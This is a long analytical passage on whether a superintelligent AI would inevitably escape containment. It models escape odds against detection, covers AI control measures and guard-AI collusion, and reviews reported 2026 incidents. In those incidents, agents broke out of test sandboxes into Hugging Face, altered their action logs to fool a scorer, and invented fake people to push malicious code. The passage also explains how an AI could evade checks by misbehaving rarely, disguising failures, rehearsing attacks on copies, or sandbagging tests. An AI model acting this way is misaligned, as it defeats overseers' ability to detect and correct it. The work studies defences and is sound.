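Contact between the guards could help either side. A guard who has been won over also argues for release, and the others already know and trust him. A guard who hasn't can warn the others, which could lower the probability that all three yield below 0.125. If the three are independent, there is an 87.5 per cent chance that at least one holds out and can report what the AI said. Researchers could find out which effect is stronger by comparing how often whole panels yield with how often their members yield alone. In 2002, Yudkowsky suggested games with a committee of gatekeepers, but said he didn't have time to run them.

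Even independent guards protect only against requests that a sensible person would refuse. Suppose the AI submits a drug design with a hidden flaw, and three honest experts have to approve it. The AI doesn't need to persuade them, because the drug has passed its trials. All three experts are reading the same results, so if the trials didn't reveal the flaw, all three will miss it.

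## The premise that defenders do not respond

If an AI's drug design has a hidden flaw that gets past every reviewer, the AI has succeeded on its first attempt. Many other attempts would fail, and what happens next depends on how the people guarding the AI respond. To cover those failures, the argument for inevitable escape needs premise 5 of the six, that the defenders do not stop the AI.

People often support this premise with the saying that a defender has to succeed every time but an attacker only once. After its bomb in a Brighton hotel failed to kill Margaret Thatcher in 1984, the IRA warned that "we only have to be lucky once". The next year the police arrested the bomber, along with other IRA members who were planning more attacks, and he never got another chance to kill her. But the IRA had many other members, and in 1991 some of them fired mortars at 10 Downing Street while her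 successor was holding a cabinet meeting.

### What a failed attempt costs

The saying is true if failed attempts leave the attacker no worse off, nobody notices them, and the attacker can keep trying indefinitely. An AI with a 1 per cent chance of escaping at each attempt would then have a 63 per cent chance of escaping within 100 attempts and a 99 per cent chance within 500.

Now suppose the defenders sometimes catch a failed attempt and end the matter, for instance by switching the AI off for good. Let *p* be the chance that an attempt succeeds, and *d* the chance that a failed attempt ends the matter. Either the AI gets out this time, or it fails without consequences and is back where it started. So the probability *c* that the safeguards eventually fail satisfies

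*c* = *p* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*)*c*,

which gives

*c* = *p*/(*p* + *d* − *pd*).

| Chance that an attempt succeeds (*p*) | Chance that a failure ends the matter (*d*) | Chance of eventual escape (*c*) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0 | 100% |
| 1% | 1% | about 50% |
| 1% | 20% | about 5% |

The saying applies only to the top row. When *p* is small, the odds of escape against capture are roughly *p* to *d*, so a safeguard that is hard to beat works if a failed attempt is much more likely to lead to capture than an attempt is to succeed. For *c* to reach 99 per cent with *p* at 1 per cent, the defenders would have to let about 9,999 of every 10,000 failed attempts pass without a capture.

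They might do that even if they noticed every one, because *d* includes what people do after noticing. If a company notices 40 per cent of failed attempts and switches the AI off after half of those, *d* is 20 per cent. If it always restarts the AI because customers are waiting, *d* is zero. It might still fix whatever the AI tried to exploit, which lowers *p*. Suppose *p* starts at 1 per cent and the company learns enough from each failure to halve it. The AI's total chance of escape then stays below 2 per cent however many times it tries. But the AI may also learn from its failures.

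Stopping one AI doesn't stop the others. If 20 companies each ran a hostile AI with an independent 5 per cent chance of escape, the chance that at least one escaped would be about 64 per cent.

In *Controlling the options AIs can pursue*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith shows how sparse or slow checking can make *d* very small. Suppose an AI needs only five bad actions to copy itself out of a company's computers, and the company checks one action in a thousand. All five actions will go unchecked 99.5 per cent of the time. If the AI needs a thousand bad actions, the company will probably check at least one, but the AI may have finished before a human reviewer comes in the next morning. The company could check everything a new AI does for the first few weeks, but a patient AI could misbehave so rarely that it would probably do nothing wrong until those weeks were over.

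Carlsmith doesn't regard these as the deepest problems. If people had AI checkers they could trust, he thinks, checking more and faster would mostly require paying for enough computing power.

### A cleverer attacker

Supporters of the claim have a good reply to the calculation, which is that the AI also affects *p* and *d*. A more capable AI picks better attempts, which raises *p*, and makes its failed attempts look like ordinary software faults, which lowers *d*.

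| | *d* = 20% | *d* = 2% |
|---|---|---|
| *p* = 1% | *c* ≈ 5% | *c* ≈ 34% |
| *p* = 10% | *c* ≈ 36% | *c* ≈ 85% |

Each tenfold change multiplies the odds of escape by roughly ten. Either change alone raises the chance of escape from about 5 per cent to about a third, and both together raise it to 85 per cent. A company that measured a 5 per cent chance for one generation of AI could therefore be badly wrong to assume the same for the next.

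But greater capability doesn't lower *d* for every safeguard. An electronic lock that shuts down after three wrong codes counts them just as reliably however intelligent the attacker is. The layered defences that Vermeer and Heitzenrater propose are useful partly for this reason, since an attacker may leave traces at each layer. But an AI with a copy of the lock's software could test thousands of attacks on the copy without setting off an alarm. The formula counts only attempts on the real safeguard. A designer who wants *d* to stay high against a more capable attacker should therefore make attacks hard to rehearse and make the alarm depend on something simple that the AI can't disguise.

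### The first critical try

An AI that understood that defenders respond to failed attacks would not keep making them. Yudkowsky argues in MIRI's edition of *AGI Ruin* that it would hide its aims until it was nearly certain of winning, and that people can't learn from a "first critical try" that kills them.

The detection formula contains a version of his point. If defenders catch every failure, *d* is 1 and *c* equals *p*. Watching for failures can't bring *c* below *p*, because a first attempt that succeeds gives defenders no failure to catch. An AI whose first attempt has a 90 per cent chance of working will get out at least 90 per cent of the time. Before that attempt, the defenders may see only good behaviour, which is also what they would see from an AI with good aims.

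An AI that has copied itself onto rented servers has escaped, but people might find the copies and shut them down. Let *r* be the chance that they notice the escape and undo it in time. The chance of an escape that lasts is then *c*(1 − *r*), or about 42 per cent if *c* is 85 per cent and *r* is 50 per cent. Yudkowsky's argument treats *r* as zero. That is reasonable for an AI that can kill everybody on the day it gets out, but much less so for one that still needs years to build factories, since people would have those years to respond.

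Yudkowsky himself expects people to notice large-scale failures. He argues that a friendly AI would have to carry out some enormous task, such as destroying all the world's AI chips, correctly and without practice. Nobody gets a thousand failed tries at that, he says, "because people will notice". People would presumably also notice a hostile AI's failures at something equally large.

The first critical try defeats the detection model only if the AI can reach a high *p* without doing anything defenders would catch, and if its success becomes irreversible before they can act. If either condition fails, detection can still do a lot of good.

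Carlsmith also argues, in *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment*, that a first critical try is frightening only if there is some independent reason to expect failure. Drinking from a new bottle of water is a first critical try at not being poisoned. If the water is poisoned, you won't get to learn from your mistake, but it very probably isn't. People also sometimes get difficult things right the first time, such as landing on the moon, because they have learned enough from similar attempts with lower stakes.

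Carlsmith thinks the core of the worry is that rehearsals of this kind may not be possible with AI. An astronaut in a simulator wants the practice to be informative, but a hostile AI has good reason to make its tests misleading. It may behave well while people can stop it and differently once they can't. This is a better argument than the fact that nobody can learn from extinction.

Even so, people can learn from an AI that tries too early. Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* proposes a strategy for early artificial general intelligence based on this hope. Developers would give top priority to safeguards that let them correct course after building or releasing a model with the wrong aims, rather than rely on getting its aims right. In the terms used here, the strategy tries to keep *d* and *r* high while AI is still weak enough for that to be possible.

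### Using one AI to guard another

Human defenders may be too slow or too unintelligent to keep *d* high against a superintelligence, so they might get another AI to help. Carlsmith examines the hypothesis that they would have to, because people will eventually build an AI agent so powerful that only other powerful AI agents can prevent it from having a decisive strategic advantage. People might need a superintelligent guard to stop a superintelligent hacker, or to check the work of a superintelligent assistant that no human understands.

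Carlsmith gives the main reason for believing this in his later essay. A superintelligence might use plans that humans couldn't have thought of, or that they wouldn't recognise as dangerous while they were under way. Either kind of plan makes the defenders' job harder, but recognising an attack is generally easier than preventing every possible one beforehand. Carlsmith compares two equally skilled robbers, one trying to steal a painting from a museum and the other hired to protect it. The second robber could have thought of any one way to steal the painting, but he might realise that there are far too many to block them all.

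Carlsmith considers the hypothesis likely if AI development continues unabated, but "not totally obvious". He gives several reasons for doubt:

- Some of the help could come from AI that isn't an agent, meaning that it doesn't pursue goals of its own. A program that only searches code for flaws is one possibility.
- People could use ordinary tools whose workings they can verify.
- Some kinds of attack may be much harder than the defence against them.
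- Humans can do part of the work, perhaps including simulated human brains if anyone ever builds them.

The hypothesis, if true, implies a new danger. If agents B, C and D together are strong enough to hold agent A in check, all four together might be strong enough to take over. The defenders would have swapped the risk that one AI turns on them for the risk that several do so jointly.

The detection formula shows how much this could matter. Let *q* be the chance that a guard AI secretly cooperates with the AI it is guarding, so that *d* is zero and the prisoner eventually gets out. Then

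*c* = *q* + (1 − *q*) × *p*/(*p* + *d* − *pd*).

With *p* at 1 per cent, *d* at 20 per cent and *q* at 10 per cent, *c* is about 14 per cent. If the guard caught every failure whenever it was honest, *c* would fall only to about 11 per cent, and nearly all the remaining risk would come from collusion.

The guards may not be able to collude, however. Carlsmith notes that they might need private channels to coordinate, and that people could block these. In *Controlling the options AIs can pursue*, he lists further precautions, most of them from earlier work by the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris. For example, people can reword everything a guard reads, which would destroy signals hidden in the choice of words. They can also slip fake attacks into the guard's work to see whether it reports them.

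Fake attacks test a guard better than fake chances to escape test a prisoner. A hostile prisoner can ignore almost every apparent chance to escape, including all the fake ones, and use a real one later. To be much help to the attackers, a treacherous guard has to let real attacks through, because reporting even one could expose the plot. It will therefore fail the test unless it can tell which attacks are fake.

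A superintelligence might be able to tell. It might also find ways of colluding or escaping that no human would recognise. Carlsmith therefore calls reliance on untrusted AIs "an extremely dicey game". He would rather start with weaker AIs that people have good reason to think aren't plotting, and combine their work into checks good enough for the next generation. He is much more hopeful about restraining early systems this way than about restraining full superintelligences. He thinks people will probably need a mature science of giving AIs good aims by the time they build superintelligences.

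Several AIs could overwhelm the defenders without agreeing to act together. A war might make power easier to seize and tempt many AIs at once, or one AI's visible attempt might lead others to join in. If two AIs break out six months apart, people may have recovered from the first escape before the second begins, but if both break out in the same week, the defenders may have no one left to deal with the second.

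### Defenders who also improve

In the arguments so far, the defenders have had fixed abilities, or help from AIs they couldn't trust. But defences would also improve in the years it takes to build a superintelligence. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, argues in *My response to AI 2027* (2025) that writers of doom scenarios tend to forget this. *AI 2027* is a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published in April 2025. In its darker ending, an AI called Consensus-1 secretly infects almost everyone with biological weapons in mid-2030 and then triggers them with a chemical spray, and drones kill the few survivors.

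Buterin objects that the leading AI in this scenario gains almost godlike powers while everyone else's defences stay roughly the same. Yet the scenario also includes cures for cancer and ageing by 2029. He argues that if the world's strongest AI can cover the prairies with factories by 2030, the second strongest can install air filters, lamps and sensors in buildings.

Buterin offers some rough figures for airborne disease. Cleaner air might cut transmission by a factor of four. If people learned immediately that they were infected and quarantined themselves, that might cut it by a factor of three, and stronger immune systems might cut it by a factor of one and a half. Together, these would cut transmission by a factor of 18. A person with measles infects about 12 to 18 others in a population without immunity, so an 18-fold cut would just about stop it spreading. But the factor of three depends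 on detecting the infection, and the weapon in *AI 2027* spreads quietly. Without that factor, the cut is only sixfold, and each measles case would still infect two or three people. To detect such a weapon, Buterin proposes sensors that continually sequence the viruses in the air, including unknown ones.

He is also unusually optimistic about software. He argues that if only an attacker had a superintelligent bug-finder, the attacker would find many flaws at first, but that developers who had one too could find the flaws before releasing the program. He adds that if a hundred million superintelligent AIs couldn't write secure code for the systems that keep people alive, we should reconsider how powerful superintelligence is. This is a good challenge to anyone who assumes that AI will be brilliant at finding flaws but no good at removing them.

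Buterin argues that a good chance of the attack partly failing might deter a superintelligent AI from starting a biological war, though he doesn't claim that people would win one. Suppose the AI values complete control at 100, its present position at 60 and losing everything at 0. Then it gains by attacking only if its chance of success is above 60 per cent. Deterrence is much weaker against an AI that expects its makers to replace it next month, because it has little to lose. Carlsmith suggests also offering AIs things they want in return for cooperating, though he expects this to work best on AIs too weak to take those things for themselves.

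Buterin says his countermeasures can work if Consensus-1 doesn't control everybody's local security forces, can't disable everybody's defences at once by hacking, and hasn't persuaded people that they needn't defend themselves. To resist persuasion, he wants people to have their own loyal AI advisers, which could be slightly less intelligent than the persuader. He accepts that defence is unrealistic if one actor gets very far ahead of everyone else.

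How likely that is depends on how AI capabilities grow, which Buterin discusses in an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. If all AIs grow exponentially at the same rate, an AI that starts 10 per cent ahead stays 10 per cent ahead. If an AI's percentage growth rate rises as it becomes more capable, the leader's advantage widens. In an invented example, an AI's power *x* grows at the rate *x*<sup>2</sup>, which gives *x*(*t*) = *x*<sub>0</sub>/(1 − *x*<sub>0</sub>*t*). One AI starts at 1.1 and another at 1. When *t* reaches 0.9, the leader has a power of 110 and its rival 10, so the leader is 11 times as powerful.

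Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, replied that even a six-month lead would probably be too big. He agreed that a trustworthy rival AI could block any particular attack, including the biological one, and that real events would probably be messier than his scenario. But the leading AI might think of an attack that its rival hadn't, or sabotage the rival's countermeasures. He would be more hopeful if several companies were within three months of one another and at least one had a trustworthy AI. He doubted that one would, because making an AI trustworthy would probably set a company back by more than three months.

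In the discussion below Kokotajlo's post, the AI researcher Tom Davidson answered that both takeover and defence require physical equipment that takes years to install, so a six-month delay seems fine. The disagreement is partly about the premise that intelligence makes up for a lack of time and materials. A few months may be decisive if an attack needs only a clever idea and some hacked computers, but the follower has much longer to respond if the attack needs an army of robots.

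### Who builds the defences

A more damaging objection to Buterin is that hostile AIs might build the defensive technology. The AI researcher Abram Demski pointed out that in *AI 2027*, AIs would develop all of it, and the best AIs belong to a single hostile coalition. If an air filter or a vaccine threatened their plan, they could fail to invent it or make a poor version. Another commenter imagined an AI that supplied filters against every virus except its own.

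Davidson thought people might catch an AI sabotaging defensive projects. A company could ask its AI for the 50 most promising projects and have human experts write their own list. If the experts had a very good idea that the AI had missed, that would be some evidence of sabotage, and the company could train the AI not to do it again.

Kokotajlo doubted that such evidence would convince enough people. He said OpenAI doesn't do most of what outside experts would recommend to prevent a dangerous concentration of power, yet nobody treats each omission as proof of bad intentions. An AI could fund many impressive defensive projects and leave out the few that would actually stop it. Lukas Finnveden, another AI researcher, replied that employees who all wanted those defences would have much more influence over their own AI than a few campaigners have over OpenAI. Kokotajlo agreed but expects the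 company's leaders to trust the AI.

Finnveden and Davidson then returned to collusion. Finnveden expected several hostile superintelligences to join forces, overthrow humanity and divide what they gained. Davidson asked why they wouldn't make deals with people instead, since a single AI that did so could inform on all the others. People can also make promises under laws they intend to keep in place, whereas the partners of an AI plotting a coup would have to trust an AI that lies. Finnveden thought that people probably wouldn't offer a large enough share of the future, and that once AIs were capable enough, people couldn't tell which of the AIs accusing one another was telling the truth. Another commenter, Thane Ruthenis, argued that unaided humans couldn't enforce a deal with a superintelligence. That is a serious problem if the AI promises to do something after it wins, but less of one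 if it hands over evidence that people can check before giving anything in return.

Yudkowsky, who said he hadn't yet read Buterin's essay, doubted that people would build defences in time. He noted that some people had developed psychosis after talking to chatbots, and that nobody had built an AI in advance to talk them out of it. He added that laboratories kept making viruses more dangerous for research even after Covid-19. These examples are fair evidence that people often neglect defences they could build, but weaker evidence about software security, because companies lose money when they get hacked and many already pay for protection.

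## How the premises can be tested

Whether people would respond to a dangerous AI in time is partly a question of fact, and trading examples such as Covid-19 won't settle it. Experiments might help if believers (who think a superintelligence would defeat any safeguard) and sceptics (who doubt it) say beforehand which results would change their minds. Each of the six premises has a test that could sway either side.

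| Premise | Test | A believer should become less confident if | A sceptic should become less confident if |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Every safeguard people would build has a flaw | Proof or calculation about a particular safeguard | A useful safeguard has a proof that covers the real equipment, and years of paid attacks find no way past it | Attackers keep getting past safeguards that had such proofs |
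| 2. The AI can find a flaw | A curve of success against capability gap, with the safeguard held fixed | The curve levels off well below 100 per cent while the AIs go on improving at other work | The curve keeps climbing towards 100 per cent |
| 3. It foresees the effects of its actions well enough | A review of real breaches, comparing what the AI expected with what happened | Stronger AIs still misjudge people and monitors, and their plans fail because of it | Plans work first time, or work despite the misjudgements |
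| 4. It has the time, materials and channel it needs | A handicap match | A modest cut in time or access stops even the strongest AI | Each generation succeeds with less than the one before |
| 5. The defenders do not stop it | An exercise with active defenders | Ordinary defenders stop nearly every attack in time | Alert defenders lose, or see the alarm and do nothing |
| 6. People build such an AI and run it behind those safeguards | A forecast that both sides accept beforehand | The date passes and the AIs still lack the abilities named | The abilities arrive on time and the safeguards are no better |

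A counterexample to premise 1 has to be a safeguard that people would really build and that leaves the AI useful. Vermeer and Heitzenrater want security engineers and AI researchers to test together their hypothesis that such safeguards exist. One test would be to publish the full design of a safeguard, give a working copy to anyone who wants to attack it, and offer large prizes. The attackers would start with most of the information that a confined superintelligence would have to work out for itself. If they all failed, we still wouldn't know whether a much more intelligent attacker could succeed with the same information.

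A handicap match would work like odds chess. Testers would reduce the AI's time, computing power or access until it could no longer win, then repeat the match with the next generation of AI.

### Attacks on networks that nobody defends

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, runs attack exercises on simulated company networks. One exercise, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely. AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to finish it.

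AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported in April 2026 that this Anthropic model was the first to finish the exercise. It finished in 3 of 10 runs and completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished in 6 of 10 runs and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. The newer version was also the first model to finish a second exercise, "Cooling Tower", which it did in 3 of 10 runs.

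AISI gave older models the same 32 steps, so the results show roughly how success has changed from older to newer models on a fixed task. Success is still rising, which supports premise 2. But AISI started the AIs inside the network, so the exercise doesn't test whether they could have got in, or whether an AI could escape a well-built box.

AISI says that its simulated networks also lack the active defenders and defensive tools that real ones often have, and that the AIs weren't penalized for doing things that would set off security alerts. It therefore can't say whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system.

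A simple calculation shows how much defenders could matter. Suppose the 32 steps are equally hard and independent of one another. A 60 per cent chance of finishing then means about a 98.4 per cent chance of getting through each step. Now suppose that each step also has a 5 per cent chance of alerting somebody who ends the attack. The chance of finishing becomes

0.6 × 0.95<sup>32</sup> ≈ 0.12.

If each step has only a 1 per cent chance of triggering an alert, the AI still finishes about 43 per cent of the time. Nobody can work out the real chance of an alert from AISI's runs, because the AIs had no reason to avoid detection. AISI plans to build networks with monitoring and people who respond in real time. A good test would run the same AI on the same network with and without defenders, and wouldn't warn the defenders when an attack was coming.

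AISI also publishes results from something close to a handicap match. In a separate set of shorter hacking tasks, it limits each AI to 2.5 million tokens, the chunks of text that a language model reads and writes, compared with 100 million in the network exercises. Six of the tasks would take a human expert eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six every time within the limit. GPT-5.5 did the same on five of them, and solved the sixth on every attempt once AISI removed the limit. So a shortage of computing power can stop a current AI, but this limit stopped GPT-5.5 on only one of the six tasks and didn't stop Mythos Preview on any. The tasks didn't require laboratory equipment or official authority, and a shortage of either might have a very different effect.

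### What a few runs can show

Ten runs don't pin down a success rate very well. For 3 successes in 10, the 95 per cent interval runs from about 7 to 65 per cent. Its ends are the solutions of

P(3 or more successes | *p*<sub>low</sub>) = 0.025 and P(3 or fewer successes | *p*<sub>high</sub>) = 0.025.

Three successes would be surprisingly many if the true rate were below 7 per cent, and surprisingly few if it were above 65 per cent. For 6 successes in 10, the interval runs from about 26 to 88 per cent.

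The two intervals overlap a great deal, so the improvement from April to May is less certain than it looks. If the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally good, chance alone would split the nine successes in the 20 runs at least as unevenly as 6 to 3 about 37 per cent of the time. The newer version is probably better, since it also finished Cooling Tower, which the older one couldn't. But AISI would need about 42 runs of each version to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between true success rates of 30 and 60 per cent.

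Even a single success proves that an AI can do something. Failure is harder to interpret. Suppose an AI makes 100 attempts to get out of a box and never succeeds. If *p* is its chance of escape per attempt, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)<sup>100</sup>. Setting that equal to 5 per cent gives

*p* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/100</sup> ≈ 0.03.

The testers can therefore be fairly confident that the rate is below about 3 per cent for that AI in that box. But an AI with a 3 per cent chance of escaping per attempt has about a 95 per cent chance of escaping at least once in its next 100 attempts, if its failures have no consequences for it. To show that the rate is below one in 10,000, the testers would need about 30,000 attempts without an escape.

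A result like this should change a believer's view only a little, and only about systems like the one tested. It would be stronger evidence if the defenders also caught most of the failed attempts, because the odds of eventual escape depend on how likely each attempt is to succeed compared with how likely it is to be caught.

### The breaches of 2026

Several AI agents got past their intended limits in 2026, outside any planned experiment. The organisations running them have published what went wrong in more detail than companies usually give about failures.

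The best-documented case is the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the agents were taking a very difficult test of hacking skill, with some safeguards turned off. Of the test's 898 tasks, 198 had not been solved by any OpenAI model, and some had no solution. Agents that got stuck looked for ways to cheat. They found previously unknown flaws in a software service inside OpenAI's network, used them to reach the internet, and broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July.

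OpenAI had several chances to stop this. In late May an internal team saw an agent exchanging messages with others and reaching the internet against the rules. On 27 June a security alert led staff to the test, but the staff on call advised that stopping it was unnecessary, according to OpenAI's technical report. After the agents' activity caused an outage in early July, OpenAI repaired the service and restarted its tests on 7 July. By the next day the agents had found new ways to exchange messages and reach the internet. The company missed some warning signs and failed to act on others, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

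Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. Another alert at OpenAI on 19 July led to a wider investigation. The next day, staff found that login details their agents had collected matched some that Hugging Face had already replaced.

Anthropic then looked through its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic's models got into the real systems of three organisations in six of 141,006 test runs. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with the company that ran the test environment had left a connection open. The earliest case dated from April. Anthropic had managed to contact two of the organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

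AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a hacking exercise in July, for which AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access. In ten of the runs, agents took unapproved actions against real people or organisations. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented fake people to argue for it, but the volunteer in charge refused the code. Constantin (2026), in *More AI agents escaped their tests, OpenAI and UK reveal*, reports that OpenAI disclosed two more cases on the same day.

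| Who ran the agents | What failed | How people found out | Premises it bears on |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Software with unknown flaws; monitoring that OpenAI hadn't turned on for this test; staff who let the test continue | Early alerts that didn't end the test, Hugging Face's own discovery, then an alert on 19 July | 1, 2, 3 and 5 |
| Anthropic | An internet connection left open by mistake | A search of old records after OpenAI's announcement | 3 and 5 |
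| AISI | No barrier failed, because AISI had allowed internet access; nobody was watching the runs live | General security monitoring flagged unusual traffic | 3 and 5 |

OpenAI's case is the strongest evidence for premise 2. The company says it had tested the sandbox, the isolated computer environment meant to contain the agents, but they still found a way out that nobody knew about. Sceptics who thought AIs could exploit only known flaws should change their minds. The other two cases add little to premise 2, because misconfigured boundaries had left the agents with access to the internet. Someone who accepts the premise can reply that people will always leave some gap. That is a fair point about ordinary practice, but misconfigured boundaries are among the easiest flaws to check for in advance.

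The evidence on premise 5 should worry a sceptic more. OpenAI's staff noticed the activity two weeks before the break-in and let it continue. AISI ended every run within an hour of the alert, but its agents had been misbehaving for up to three days by then. AISI adds that the margin between failure and success was sometimes narrow and depended on an alert person rather than a technical barrier.

OpenAI claims that its current monitoring of the agents' written reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. This may well be true, but OpenAI improved its monitoring with hindsight, and on 27 June an alert alone wasn't enough. A more relevant change is its new rule that staff must pause the activity behind the most severe alerts unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. An exercise could measure how well staff follow this rule after a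 month of false alarms. Monitoring also has to cover the agents, and CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system* reports an estimate that only 75 to 94 per cent of OpenAI's internal traffic from its stronger agents was eligible for monitoring.

### Agents that guessed wrong

The most detailed evidence about foresight comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

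Within hours of starting to communicate, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct answer to any of their tasks. But they wrongly believed that the automatic scorer would also check how they had obtained the answer, and they broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. The attack was a large criminal operation by human standards, but it did not raise their scores, which were all they were trying to improve.

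The agents in the other cases misjudged things too. Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, considered whether it was on the real internet and decided it wasn't, partly because the computers' clocks gave the year as 2026. AISI's agent used fake supporters to try to persuade the volunteer, but failed.

These errors are good evidence that current AI can't predict near-perfectly. But OpenAI's agents escaped and broke into another company even though they were badly wrong about why they needed to. This supports the weaker premise that an AI can find something that works and correct itself as it goes.

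The cases are also weaker evidence about an AI that wants its freedom. Anthropic saw no model pursuing a goal of its own, and none of its models tried to copy itself elsewhere. All these agents were trying to pass a test. An AI that wanted to stay free would have had more reason to hide from the security team and to prepare somewhere to go afterwards. People regained control in July, but that doesn't show they would regain it from such an AI.

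The breaches also do not give a general rate of escape. Anthropic's figures come to about one run in 23,500 and AISI's to about one in 12, but AISI's agents had open internet access by design, and few of Anthropic's runs were likely to lead anywhere outside. The rate also varied by model. Nine of AISI's ten problem runs came from 43 runs of Mythos 5, and the other came from 35 runs of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. OpenAI later found that the agents' tendency to attack its infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they had the public product's instructions and surrounding software.

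The runs weren't independent. Some of AISI's agents found and reused accounts that an earlier agent had left for them, and OpenAI's agents pooled their discoveries. The usual formulas for confidence intervals assume independent runs, so they would make a rate estimated from these cases look more precise than it is.

Breaches that nobody noticed are missing from the record. According to The Decoder, METR wants AI companies to log breaches systematically and to have the most serious ones investigated in depth, ideally by independent researchers. That would make the next review better evidence, especially if the logs included failed attempts. Such investigations are hard. In METR's own, staff had about 1,300 very long transcripts and had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable.

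### Weaker systems and hidden behaviour

Every test so far has used an AI far short of superintelligence, and Yudkowsky expects many problems to appear only in stronger systems. His example, in items 12 and 13 of MIRI's edition of *AGI Ruin*, is an AI deceiving its makers. He adds there that a problem may also return after a first patch has suppressed it.

A problem returned after OpenAI patched it in early July. But people could still switch off and study the system, so at least some of the problems Yudkowsky expects appear early. The agents also investigated how to alter the records of their own actions, because they expected the scorer to read those records. METR found small alterations in about 7 per cent of the transcripts it examined. Deceiving a scorer is close to the behaviour Yudkowsky describes, though these agents were hiding that they had cheated on a test, rather than hiding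 long-term aims.

Yudkowsky considers whether people could deliberately make later problems appear early, in weaker systems. They would have to predict all the problems, produce them in the weaker systems, and find solutions that still worked on the stronger one. This sounds hard, as he says, but testing a safeguard can require less. The tester doesn't have to anticipate every reason an AI might have for trying to get past the safeguard, but does have to anticipate what a stronger AI could do to get past it.

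AISI's forecasts show how quickly extrapolation can fail. In November 2025 it estimated that the length of hacking task that AIs could complete with 80 per cent reliability was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends. AISI now has trouble measuring the best models on these tasks because they solve nearly all of them.

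Whether an AI's success rate will keep rising can be as uncertain as how fast it will rise. Suppose three generations of AI get past the same safeguard in 2, 6 and 14 of 50 runs. The odds of success have roughly tripled each time. If that continues, the next three generations will succeed about 54, 78 and 91 per cent of the time. But the same results would also fit a curve that levels off at 30 per cent, perhaps because success in the other 70 per cent of runs depends on guessing a random code that nobody can guess. Testing the next generation 50 times would usually tell the two curves apart, since the first implies about 27 successes and the second about 15, but it wouldn't show what happens ten generations later.

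An AI that hides its abilities creates a problem that more runs can't solve. Suppose you think there is an even chance that an AI could escape at least one time in ten if it tried. Suppose also that an AI with this ability has a 20 per cent chance of deliberately failing every test. After 100 runs without an escape, the chance that it has the ability is about

(0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5) ≈ 0.17.

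The hundred runs have almost ruled out the possibility that the AI was able to defeat the safeguard and was trying to. A million more runs would leave the figure at 17 per cent, because an AI that is holding back would fail those too.

Testers can avoid part of this problem by using attackers whose motives aren't in doubt. Human experts who earn a prize for getting past the safeguard have no reason to hold back, and testers can give them AI tools, the full design and an inside accomplice. Such a team is still much less capable than a superintelligence, but a superintelligence could presumably defeat any safeguard that the team can. Researchers also study how well weaker overseers can supervise stronger AI systems as the gap between them grows.

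Tests in a simulated world may also make some AIs look more dangerous than they would be outside it. In one of the 2026 breaches, an unreleased Anthropic model attacked a real company while it believed the company was part of the exercise, then stopped when it realised the company was real. However, Opus 4.7, an older model, carried on after recognising that its target was real, and Anthropic warns against concluding much from three isolated incidents.

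### What has to wait for a forecast

Some parts of the premises can be tested without extrapolation. A proof that covers the real equipment applies to any attacker, however intelligent. Researchers can also measure now how long a chemical reaction takes, how quickly security staff respond to an alarm, and whether their managers let them shut down a profitable system. These measurements are relevant to premises 4 and 5, although a cleverer AI may find a plan that doesn't need the reaction, or an attack that sets off no alarm.

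Researchers can test premises 2 and 3 on today's AIs, but have to extrapolate the results to a superintelligence. Premise 6 is about the future, so the only fair test is a forecast that both sides write down beforehand. They should specify the AI's abilities, the date, the safeguard and who will judge the result. That would stop a believer from excusing a failed forecast by saying the AI wasn't "sufficiently capable", and a sceptic from saying afterwards that the safeguard wasn't a serious one.

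For example, both sides could agree on a defended network, keep an unchanged copy of it, and forecast whether the best AI available in two years will escape from it in at least half of 50 runs. They should also forecast whether that AI will escape from the best safeguard in use at that time, since premise 6 depends on whether AI improves faster than safeguards do.

Suppose the believer gives the first event a 70 per cent chance and the sceptic gives it 20 per cent. An onlooker who thought the two equally likely to be right should now put the chance that the believer is right at about 78 per cent if the event happens and about 27 per cent if it doesn't. If both had given it 60 per cent, the result wouldn't favour either, and they would need to test a harder network or choose a different date.
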